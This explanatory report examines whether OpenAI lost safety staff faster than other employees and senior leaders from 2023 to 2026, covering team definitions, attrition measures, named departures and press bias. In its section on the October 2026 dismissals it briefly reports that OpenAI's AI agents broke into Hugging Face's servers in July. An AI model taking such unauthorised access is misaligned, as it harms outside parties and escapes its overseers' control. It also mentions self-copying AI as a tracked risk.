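# Whether OpenAI lost safety staff faster than it lost other staff and senior leaders

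## The claim, the events and the measures

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, has a founding charter that commits it to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all humanity. The company defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most of the economically valuable work people do now. Some researchers think such systems could escape human control, and OpenAI has employed people since its founding to work on preventing that. From late 2023 onwards, many of them left, as did founders, executives and research heads who did not work on safety. Over the same period, OpenAI hired fast enough to more than double its staff within a year. A list of departed safety researchers is therefore not enough to establish that OpenAI lost them faster than it lost other staff or senior leaders.

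Two news reports from 2024 seem to conflict. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. By his count, the group had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. A few weeks later, Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* reported a data firm's check of 702 employees who had signed a staff letter the previous November. Only 41 of them, about 6%, had left by September.

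Kokotajlo's figure and a low company-wide departure rate can both be right. Thirty people made up roughly 4% of a company of about 770, so losing 14 of them would raise the company-wide rate by less than two percentage points. His figure does not show whether a loss of that size was unique to safety work.

### The safety teams

"Safety" at OpenAI has meant several teams with rather different jobs. In a December 2023 talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAl*, Aleksander Madry, who was then setting up one of these teams, placed them along a spectrum (Madry, 2023). Safety Systems, at one end, worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's own products, while Superalignment, at the other, worried about bad AIs harming people. Madry's new team, Preparedness, was in between and worried about bad people doing bad things with AI.

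Safety Systems deals mainly with current models, according to The Decoder's report on OpenAI's three safety teams of that period. Superalignment had the more speculative task of finding ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Preparedness tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and tries to forecast which ones are coming. When OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, it listed dangers including cyberattacks, persuasion tailored to the individual, biological and nuclear threats, and AI that copies itself without human help. By the end of 2025, the head of Preparedness was part of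 the Safety Systems organisation, according to a job listing that SiliconANGLE (2025) described.

Two smaller teams did little or no work on the models themselves. AGI Readiness advised the company on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could cope with increasingly capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, explained in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that his audience was the executives and the board. Mission Alignment, created in September 2024, had the job of promoting the company's stated mission that AGI should benefit everyone. It had seven employees when it was disbanded, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Some press accounts loosely call it the successor to Superalignment, which was a technical research programme with a much larger staff.

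### November 2023 to July 2026

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Most of the staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return (hereafter "the November 2023 letter"), and Sutskever soon said publicly that he regretted his part. Within a week of the firing OpenAI announced that Altman would return (DW, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, 2023), and it formally reinstated him on 29 November. Only one of the four board members who had fired him kept a seat (Capital Brief, *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO*).

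So many employees signed the letter that it serves as a nearly complete, dated list of who worked at OpenAI that month. Outsiders seldom get such a list for a private company.

Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, though he did not formally leave until the following May (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Several safety researchers left in between. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) lists William Saunders and Kokotajlo, who resigned, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company reportedly fired for leaking information. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours.

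By 17 May OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team, ten months after announcing it. The company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them, and Kahn gives no sign that they lost their jobs. Kokotajlo later said that some of them continued similar research elsewhere in the company. The end of a team and the departure of its members are separate events, but readers can easily mistake headlines about one for news of the other. In July OpenAI also moved Madry from Preparedness to a job on AI reasoning. He stayed at the company, and OpenAI said he would still work on safety.

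The best-known departures outside safety came on 25 September 2024. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving, and within hours so did Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. In a post quoted in Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024), Altman wrote that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably". He announced the same day that Joshua Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. Zoph has since returned to OpenAI.

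A month later Brundage resigned and the company broke up his AGI Readiness team. It was the second safety team OpenAI disbanded in 2024, as NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* noted. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined other teams.

In 2026, as in 2024, safety staff and other leaders left in the same months. Early in the year OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, transferred its staff and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. In April three product leaders left on a single day: Kevin Weil, whom OpenAI had hired as chief product officer; Bill Peebles, who ran the video generator Sora; and Srinivas Narayanan, the technology chief for business products. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, left in July. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new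 title is vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

In the same month that Heidecke left, Achiam also left and Fidji Simo, the head of applications, stepped down for health reasons. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a tally on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, counted at least 11 executives and project leaders who had left since April. Most of the people it names worked on products, computing infrastructure or commercial strategy.

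### How to measure a loss

A hypothetical company has a safety team of 10 people and 1,000 other employees. Over one year, 5 people leave the team and 50 leave the rest of the company.

The *attrition rate* is the share of a defined group that leaves the company within a stated period, whether by resignation or dismissal. It is 5 out of 10, or 50%, for the safety team and 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, for everyone else. The *retention rate* is the share of the group still employed at the end of the period, which is 50% for the safety team and 95% for everyone else. "Turnover" often means departures in general, but some industry sources count only departures after which the employer fills the position.

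The *rate ratio* is one group's attrition rate divided by another's over the same period. Here it is 50% divided by 5%, which is 10. Safety staff left at ten times the rate of their colleagues, even though only 5 of them left, compared with 50 people from the rest of the company. A newspaper that counts all departures could therefore give a different impression from one that interviews the safety team.

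Hiring can distort the rate ratio. Suppose the invented company also hires 1,000 people outside safety during the year, none of whom leaves. It ends the year with 1,950 employees outside the safety team. Dividing the 50 departures by that closing figure gives an attrition rate of 2.6% instead of 5%, which raises the rate ratio from 10 to nearly 20 even though no one else has left. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to about 1,700 between November 2023 and September 2024, so using its closing headcount could cause the same problem.

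The usual remedy is to follow a *fixed cohort*, the people employed on one date (in the example, the original 10 and the original 1,000), so that later hires cannot change the result. This method misses anyone who joins after that date and leaves before the end of the period. That may not matter much over ten months, but over three years, at a company growing this quickly, the cohort becomes a small and rather unrepresentative part of the staff.

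The safety team's attrition rate is also less certain because the team is small. One more departure from the team of 10 would raise its rate from 50% to 60%, while one more from the other 1,000 staff would raise theirs from 5% to 5.1%. A *confidence interval* shows this uncertainty as a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. By a standard method, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 81% for the safety team and 3.7% to 6.5% for everyone else. For the rate ratio of 10, the interval is roughly 5 to 20. In this example, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

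The calculation assumes that each person decides separately, which real colleagues often don't do. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up", which is some reassurance, but Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever. When people leave in clusters, the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for counting errors. For example, if the team had 14 members and somebody forgot four who stayed, the true attrition rate was 36%, whatever the interval around the mistaken figure.

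### Three comparisons

Whether OpenAI lost safety staff faster depends on the group they are compared with. Three comparison groups are worth using, and the answer may differ between them.

All other OpenAI staff are the most obvious comparison group, and there are enough of them to make their attrition rate fairly precise. But the people Kokotajlo had in mind were mostly researchers, several of them prominent, while the comparison group includes everyone else at the company. A high rate ratio might therefore reflect something about safety work at OpenAI, or equally the fact that well-known AI researchers had other places to go in 2024.

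Comparing safety staff with OpenAI's senior leaders helps test that second possibility. Senior leaders are founders, executives, vice presidents and heads of major teams, identified by the post they held at the start of the period. If they left about as often as safety staff did, a high departure rate among safety staff looks less distinctive. Both groups are small, and they overlap because Sutskever and Leike belong to both. The groups also differ in seniority, since the safety group is a whole team that includes junior members.

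The last comparison is with the industry, meaning other technology companies and, where figures exist, other AI laboratories. It is needed because a high rate ratio could mean either that safety staff left unusually often or that other staff left unusually rarely, and figures from inside OpenAI are not enough to determine which.

In the invented company, the same five departures from the safety team can give very different answers depending on the comparison group. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 other employees were senior leaders and 8 of them left, an attrition rate of 40%. The safety team's rate ratio against them is only 1.25, which is hardly a difference with groups this small. If similar companies lose 15% of their staff in a year, the safety team left at more than three times the industry's rate and the rest of the company at a third of it, so part of the original tenfold gap comes from how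 contented or well paid everyone else was. And if rival laboratories lost 45% of their own safety researchers that year, the team's 50% was about normal for the field.

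## Who counts as safety staff and what counts as leaving

Kokotajlo's estimate covered about 30 people who worked on the risks of AGI. Two months after Goldman reported it, an article in Fortune (2024) put the loss at around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff". That phrase also includes people who test new models before release or stop ChatGPT from answering dangerous requests. Kokotajlo had not counted them, so his estimate doesn't apply to safety staff as a whole.

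### Three definitions of the safety group

A *narrow* definition covers the Superalignment team and the researchers on other teams who worked closely with it. Few people would dispute that they count as safety staff, because their job was to keep future AI systems under control. But this definition leaves out Brundage, as well as Kokotajlo himself, who worked on governance.

A *middle* definition adds policy research, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. Someone who forecasts whether a model could help build a biological weapon is working on long-term risks, whatever the team is called. This definition is probably also closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind. Goldman's article lists Todor Markov among those who left, and Madry mentioned a Todor, presumably the same person, in a December 2023 talk as an early member of Preparedness.

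The boundary of the middle group is unclear, though. Brundage wrote in his farewell message, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* reproduced, that OpenAI's economic researchers had until recently belonged to AGI Readiness. Economists are hard to count as safety staff, so it seems best to leave them out.

A *broad* definition also includes Safety Systems, the model policy team (which writes OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave) and similar work on current products. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Zico Kolter, the board member who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, used roughly this definition when he testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman in May 2026. There is also a technical argument that AGI safety is hard to separate from work on current products, since, as Goldman pointed out, AGI safety researchers came up with some of the most effective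 ways of controlling today's models. The drawback of the broad definition is that a heavy loss among 30 people could barely show in the figures for a group several times that size.

The middle definition suits the question best for 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't work after that because OpenAI reorganized the work. A company spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and by the end of the year the head of Preparedness was part of Safety Systems. Anyone measuring departures in 2026 has little choice but to use the broad definition, so the 2024 and 2026 rates will cover different kinds of groups.

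### How many people the teams had

Few sources give the size of OpenAI's safety teams. Leike gave a figure for Superalignment in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview published three weeks after OpenAI announced the team, and thought it might grow to 30 people by the end of that year. Most of the other figures come from reports about teams that were closing.

| Group | People | Date | Source |
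|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | about 20 | July 2023 | AXRP |
| Superalignment, after both leaders resigned | about 25 | May 2024 | Kahn |
| AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's estimate | about 30, falling to about 16 | before the 2024 departures; August 2024 | Goldman |
| Mission Alignment | 7 | early 2026 | Platformer |
| All safety teams | about 200 | May 2026 | *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* |
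| Policy research, AGI Readiness, Preparedness, Safety Systems, model policy | no published figure found | | |

The sizes of the middle and broad groups in November 2023 are therefore unknown. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 is the closest available for the middle group, but he is very unlikely to have counted whole teams. Superalignment alone had about 27 members in early May 2024, including Sutskever and Leike, and adding everyone in policy research and Preparedness would almost certainly have brought the total well above 30.

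He must have judged person by person who really worked on AGI risk. Goldman's article names several of the people who left but none of the 16 who stayed, so outsiders cannot check his total. If a broader count found 40 people and the same 14 departures, the attrition rate would be 35% instead of 47%.

Kolter's figure of 200 can't be used to calculate a departure rate for 2024. Dividing the 14 departures by 200 gives 7%, but that compares departures in 2024 with the staff after nearly two more years of hiring.

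Departure counts still allow a rough check of the claim that half of all safety-focused staff had left. If 100 people met the broad definition in November 2023, half would be 50 departures, but the data firm's check of the November 2023 letter found only 41 from the whole company by September. That check left out the few people who never signed, and the broad group may have had fewer than 100 people. Even so, the claim is very hard to believe for any group but the smaller one Kokotajlo described.

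### People who could go in more than one group

The safest rule is to classify people by the job they held when the study period began. If the period begins in November 2023, that is their job just before the board fired Altman. Several of the best-known people moved into or out of safety work later, and this rule keeps those moves from changing who is in each group.

Sutskever was an OpenAI cofounder and a leader of Superalignment, so he counts as a senior leader and, under every definition, as safety staff. However, Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving, so a list of safety staff drawn up that December might reasonably have left him out.

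John Schulman, another cofounder, is harder to classify. Goldman's article includes him among the departed AGI safety researchers, and Obsolete describes him as the company's alignment lead. But Leike was head of alignment in November 2023, and Schulman took over only after Leike resigned, so the start-date rule counts him as a senior leader outside safety. Removing him from Kokotajlo's figures leaves 13 departures out of 29 people, or 45%, so his classification has little effect on the departure rate.

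Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems until Heidecke succeeded her in 2024, The Next Web reported. She therefore belongs to the broad group and the senior leaders. In July 2024 she and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness from Madry, according to Reuters (2024), so she would move into the middle group on a list dated August 2024, three months before she left the company. Madry was head of Preparedness at the start, so he belongs to the middle and broad groups and the senior leaders.

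Achiam's classification depends almost entirely on the date. In September 2024 he became head of Mission Alignment, which took over some of AGI Readiness's projects, so he would belong in the middle group on a list made that autumn. By spring 2026 he was chief futurist and arguably outside safety, though Gizmodo included his July 2026 resignation in a timeline of OpenAI's safety leaders. He held neither title in November 2023, so a cohort defined as of that month has to be based on the job he was doing then.

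Sutskever, Leike, Weng and Madry are both safety staff and senior leaders. A comparison of the two groups should count these four as safety staff only, because including anyone in both groups brings the two departure rates closer together. Because the groups are so small, the calculation is worth repeating with the four counted as senior leaders only.

Classifying people by what they said on leaving would overstate the departure rate of safety staff, because only leavers write farewell posts. Someone who resigned with a long post about the dangers of AGI would count as safety staff whatever their job was, but a colleague with the same job and views who stayed would not.

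The invented company has 10 safety staff and 1,000 others. If 5 of the 50 people who left other teams had written about their worries over safety, counting them as safety staff would change 5 departures out of 10 into 10 out of 15. The safety group's attrition rate would rise from 50% to 67%, and the rate ratio from 10 to nearly 15. Colleagues who had the same worries but stayed wrote nothing, so they would not be added to the safety group's denominator.

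A count based on public statements can also be too low, because it misses safety researchers who left quietly. When Kahn was writing in May 2024, OpenAI had been making departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned.

### Transfers, dismissals and returns

Staff who transfer to another team at OpenAI still count as members of the group they started in, and count as losses only if they leave the company. Treating the 25 or so people whom OpenAI reassigned from Superalignment as departures would give that team an attrition rate of 100% and double-count anyone who later resigned. The same rule applies to the members of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

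Under this rule, the reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team also adds no departures by itself, whether or not OpenAI disbanded the team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that it had, and OpenAI denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts and adds that nobody appears to have lost a job.

Dismissals count as leaving. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 and three safety researchers in October 2026. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) criticized the later firings, and *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about them. The reasons for those firings are disputed, but OpenAI lost three people either way. For a fair comparison, dismissals must also count for engineers and executives.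 A separate figure for resignations alone would help show how willing people were to stay.

This report counts employees on leave as current staff, so Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, remains in the cohort throughout despite his extended leave of absence in 2024. It dates Sutskever's exit to his formal departure in May 2024, not his last day at work. The choice makes no difference to a comparison that runs to September 2024, because both dates fall inside the period.

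A measure of attrition needs a minimum absence before someone counts as having left. On 18 November 2023, *The Information* reported that Madry, research director Jakub Pachocki and researcher Szymon Sidor had resigned over Altman's firing, according to *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023). Less than three weeks later, Madry submitted a statement to a Senate forum as OpenAI's head of preparedness (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). Counting his resignation as attrition would mean also counting Altman's firing, although OpenAI announced Altman's return within a week.

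It seems sensible to ignore any gap in employment shorter than three months. Zoph counts as a departure and then as a new hire. He left in September 2024, cofounded Murati's startup Thinking Machines Lab, and returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, according to Fortune (2026). The three-month limit is arbitrary, but none of these gaps is close to it.

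Someone who, like Zoph, was at OpenAI in November 2023, left, and came back before the end of the period counts as having left but is still employed on the closing date. The attrition and retention rates over three years may therefore add up to slightly more than 100%.

### Leaving safety work without leaving OpenAI

A team can lose all its leaders while its attrition rate stays at zero, if they move to other jobs at the same company. This nearly happened to Preparedness. Three of its leaders took other jobs at OpenAI: Madry in July 2024, Candela in spring 2025, and Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from its rival Anthropic to run the team, in summer 2026.

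Their new jobs involved different amounts of safety work. Candela became what he called an "intern" on a team that applies AI to healthcare, which is a clear exit from safety work, though a spokesperson told Obsolete that he would probably stay involved in preparedness somehow. Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, which most people in the field would call safety research. Madry falls between them, since Fortune (2025) described safety as "a related part of the job" in his new role. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power, so his move may have mattered more than many resignations.

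Because of these moves, the report should also measure the share of the starting group that no longer does safety work at OpenAI, whether they left the company or changed jobs within it. A workable test is whether a person's main job still falls inside the broad definition. Candela would count as a loss, Scandinaro would not, and Madry's classification would depend on how much of his time he spent on safety. Leaving aside people who quit and later return to safety work, this share is at least as high as the attrition rate because it counts internal moves as well as departures.

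The departure rate is almost impossible to calculate for staff below team leader. Kolter testified that other teams had taken on some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which fits Kokotajlo's account, but neither gave a number.

The distinction even affects how to read Kokotajlo's own figures. Goldman's article opens by saying that nearly half of the group had left the company, but Kokotajlo was counting people who had worked on AGI safety, with "only about 16 left". If he meant that 16 people were still doing that work, some of the other 14 might have changed teams but stayed at OpenAI. If three of them had, the attrition rate would fall from 47% to 37%. The article's opening makes departures from the company the more natural reading, and the names of those who left could be used to check it.

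## Safety departures since November 2023

### Kokotajlo's estimate

Kokotajlo told Goldman that, by his estimate, the number of AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That is an attrition rate of 47%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 64%. Even 30% would be a heavy loss for part of one year.

The interval is calculated as if both figures were exact, but Kokotajlo was clearly rounding. The departure rate would be 39% if the group had 28 members and 17 remained, and 53% if it had 32 members and 15 remained.

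Kokotajlo's number of departures roughly matches the number of people who can be named. Goldman lists ten who left: Sutskever and Leike in May, and then Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Markov and Schulman. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner had left by the end of April, which makes 13. Pavel Izmailov, Ryan Lowe and Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on alignment or policy, left by May and would bring the total to 16, though Kokotajlo may not have considered all three AGI safety staff.

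The names also remove most of the doubt about whether his 14 included people who had only changed teams, because all ten people Goldman lists left the company. If the group had 30 members, those departures alone are an attrition rate of 33%, or 43% if Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner also belonged to the group.

The 30 is much harder to check, because nobody has published a roster. Kokotajlo had quit in April, four months before the interview, so he didn't see most of the departures from the inside. His friends still doing AGI safety work at OpenAI presumably kept him informed. But he was more likely to hear that someone had resigned than that someone had stayed, so he could have lost track of a few people who stayed, which would make his rate too high. Counting new hires among the 16 would make it too low. If two of the 16 had joined during 2024, only 14 of the original 30 would remain,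 and that group's attrition rate would be 53%.

Kokotajlo was also a public critic of OpenAI who had called the race to develop AGI "reckless", which is a reason to want a second source for the figure of 30. The named departures suggest that he did not exaggerate the figure of 14.

He gave no exact start date either. Goldman wrote of "the past several months", and Kokotajlo described a slow exodus during 2024. The annual rate depends on when the period began. If the 14 left between January and August, and the group had kept shrinking at the same pace, about 61% of it would have left within a year. If the period began with the board crisis in November 2023, the annual figure is about 56%. Both conversions are shaky because most of the named departures clustered from May onwards, and those who remained may have been the most willing to stay.

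OpenAI did not answer Goldman's first request for comment, but a spokesperson supplied a statement for an update the next day. The spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial, but gave no headcount and did not dispute Kokotajlo's. OpenAI has personnel records and could easily have corrected a wildly wrong figure, so its silence is evidence in his favour, but only weak evidence because companies often decline to discuss staffing.

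### Named departures from 2024 to 2026

Kokotajlo's estimate is the last to cover a whole group. After August 2024, the evidence is mostly news reports about individuals. The table combines these individuals with the earlier names and leaves out anyone who only changed jobs within OpenAI.

| Date of exit | Name | Post or team | Type of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | William Saunders | Superalignment | Resigned |
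| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Resigned |
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | Dismissed |
| By May 2024 | Pavel Izmailov | Alignment research, earlier | Dismissed |
| By May 2024 | Ryan Lowe, Cullen O'Keefe | Alignment research; policy research | Left, type unclear |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | Resigned |
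| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-leader of Superalignment | Resigned |
| May to August 2024 | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | AGI safety research | Resigned |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | Cofounder, alignment lead after Leike | Resigned |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | Resigned |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Former head of Safety Systems | Resigned |
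| Around the end of November 2024 | Rosie Campbell | Policy research | Resigned |
| End of 2025 | Andrea Vallone | Head of model policy | Resigned |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, former head of Mission Alignment | Resigned |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Head of Safety Systems | Resigned |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of safety teams | Left, type unclear |
| By August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | Left, type unclear |
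| By early October 2026 | David Robinson | Safety Systems, launch safety reports | Resigned |
| About 1 October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | Safety research and programme management | Dismissed |

That is 28 people: 19 in 2024, one in 2025 and eight in 2026.

Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years, and he left two days later, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Campbell, who had worked closely with him on policy, followed about a month later. Given their work, Kokotajlo had probably counted both of them among the 16 who remained in August. If so, at least 16 of the original 30 (53%) had left by the end of the year.

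The date chosen for a departure can change the period it falls in, as Vallone's case shows. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that she had told colleagues of her plans a month earlier but would stay until the end of the year. Gizmodo dated her departure to a year after Brundage's, which is closer to the announcement. The table uses the end of the year, because an employee working out her notice is still employed.

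A similar problem affects the summer of 2026. One sentence in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* appears to say that the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist left in the same August week as Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, had reported the departure of Heidecke, the head of safety, on 10 July, and Gizmodo dated the resignation of Achiam, the chief futurist, to a few days before that. Treating the Axios report as news of further departures would count both men twice.

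It is also debatable whether some people in the table count as safety staff. Bakalar's ethics job does not match any team Kolter described in court, and Achiam had become chief futurist by the time he left. Axios included both in its report on a run of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. They stay in the table as borderline cases, and any rate for 2026 is worth calculating with and without them.

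Robinson is a clearer case, even though press accounts gave him different ranks. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches and left after three and a half years at the company. A Chinese news item, TMTPost's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人离职*, called him the head of Safety Systems. That looks like a mistake, since The Next Web had reported in July that Saachi Jain was the organisation's interim head. Robinson belongs to the broad safety group either way, but the job title TMTPost gave him would also place him among the senior leaders.

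A cohort of staff employed at OpenAI in November 2023 would include Robinson, who must have joined by about the spring of that year, but not Bakalar, who left after less than a year. In his resignation essay, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". By late 2026 most OpenAI staff had joined after November 2023, so a count of everyone who left safety work in 2026 mixes remaining members of the original cohort with much newer employees.

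### The October 2026 dismissals

The three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had jobs related to overseeing its most advanced models. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang, the third, was a programme manager on the safety team.

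OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but OpenAI did not publish the specifics.

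The three published a joint letter on 8 October denying that they had leaked concerns about a model to the press or done anything improper in their dealings with METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

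OpenAI dismissed five of the 28 people in the table, three of them in 2026, so leaving out dismissals would cut that year's count from eight to five. The other five departures that year may not all have been voluntary, since a company can push someone out and still announce a resignation. One of Axios' sources described the wider executive changes that summer as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

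### Safety headcount in 2026

Vallone is the only named safety departure for 2025. The departure rate for that year can't be calculated because no safety headcount has been found, and the size of her own team is also unknown.

The evidence is better for 2026. In May, Kolter said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, a figure that covers the broad group. In *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he lists teams including Safety Systems, Preparedness, model policy, an alignment team that helps train models to fit human values, and other teams that focus on investigations.

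A second estimate from that spring gives the same number. In March, Olson (2026) published a rough count of safety staff at the leading AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI. Her column appeared two months before Kolter testified, so she can't have taken the number from him, but both figures may have come from OpenAI. Mentat objects that nobody has defined what counts as safety work in these totals. The same problem applies to Kolter's figure, although his list of teams shows roughly what he meant.

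OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to an organisation chart by Palazzolo in *OpenAI*, so the 200 people in the safety group make up about 4% of staff.

Six people in the table clearly belonged to that group and left in the five months or so after Kolter testified: Heidecke, Agarwal, Robinson, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. That is 3% of 200 people, or about 7% a year at the same pace. Adding Achiam and Bakalar brings the five-month figure to 4%.

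These percentages are minimums, because some departures may have gone unreported. If 14 more members of the group had left over the same five months without being reported, the rate would be 10% instead of 3%.

The broad group's attrition rate in mid-2026 was very probably well below the 47% Kokotajlo estimated for 2024, even if some departures went unreported. To match his figure, the group of 200 would have had to lose 94 people, and the press named no more than eight. It is hard to believe that reporters, who were covering OpenAI's safety problems closely, missed more than 80 departures in a few months. Conditions may still not have improved for the people Kokotajlo had in mind, because a small group working on long-term risk could have lost half its members again in 2026 without much changing a rate calculated over 200 people.

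### Reporting bias

Journalists do not report every departure from OpenAI, and they probably report safety departures more often than others. Robinson's departure was widely covered even though he was not an executive. Business Insider broke the story, TechCrunch followed it up, The Atlantic published his essay and a Chinese technology site carried the news. A week later NPR broadcast an interview with him, published online under the title *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). The press would probably not have covered an engineer with the same length of service who left that week for a start-up.

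The difference in press coverage can badly distort a comparison. In the invented company, 5 of the 10 safety staff and 50 of the 1,000 others leave, so the true attrition rates are 50% and 5%, a ratio of 10. If newspapers report 4 of the safety departures but only 5 of the others, the rates calculated from press reports would be 40% and 0.5%, a ratio of 80. Looking up everyone who signed the November 2023 letter avoids this problem because both engineers and safety researchers signed it.

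An ordinary employee's departure may make the news more because of the complaint that comes with it than because of the team the employee worked on. Suchir Balaji, an AI researcher, left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years. His departure became a major story only in October, Meyer reported, when he told the New York Times that the company had broken copyright law in training its models. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics, resigned in 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon, and The Decoder covered her objections. Neither worked on safety, so neither belongs in the table. Leike's resignation made news twice in one week. After he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", The Verge published a story about the post.

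Safety staff may have more complaints of this kind, or more reporters may ask them for such complaints. Either way, many public resignations over safety are poor evidence of a high attrition rate.

Loose labelling adds to the bias. When OpenAI reassigned Madry in July 2024, the headline was *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* (Palazzolo). A reader collecting headlines could easily count him as a departure. Meyer included Murati, the chief technology officer, in a string of resignations that he thought were mostly connected with OpenAI's approach to safety. Counting her as safety staff on that basis would shift a departure from the senior leaders to the safety group.

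Among senior leaders the bias should be much smaller, because their departures make news whatever their job. When Lightcap left in August 2026, Fortune (2026) listed other recent exits, mostly of people who ran products or commercial operations. One was Zoph, who had left for a second time in June, five months after returning. News reports are therefore a reasonable basis for comparing safety leaders with other leaders, but a poor one for comparing safety researchers with engineers.

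Some pressures instead hide safety departures. Until OpenAI said, as VentureBeat reported, that it would not enforce its agreements against criticising the company, people who left had a financial reason to go quietly. Those who left afterwards could explain themselves more freely, so public resignations could have risen in mid-2024 even if total resignations had not.

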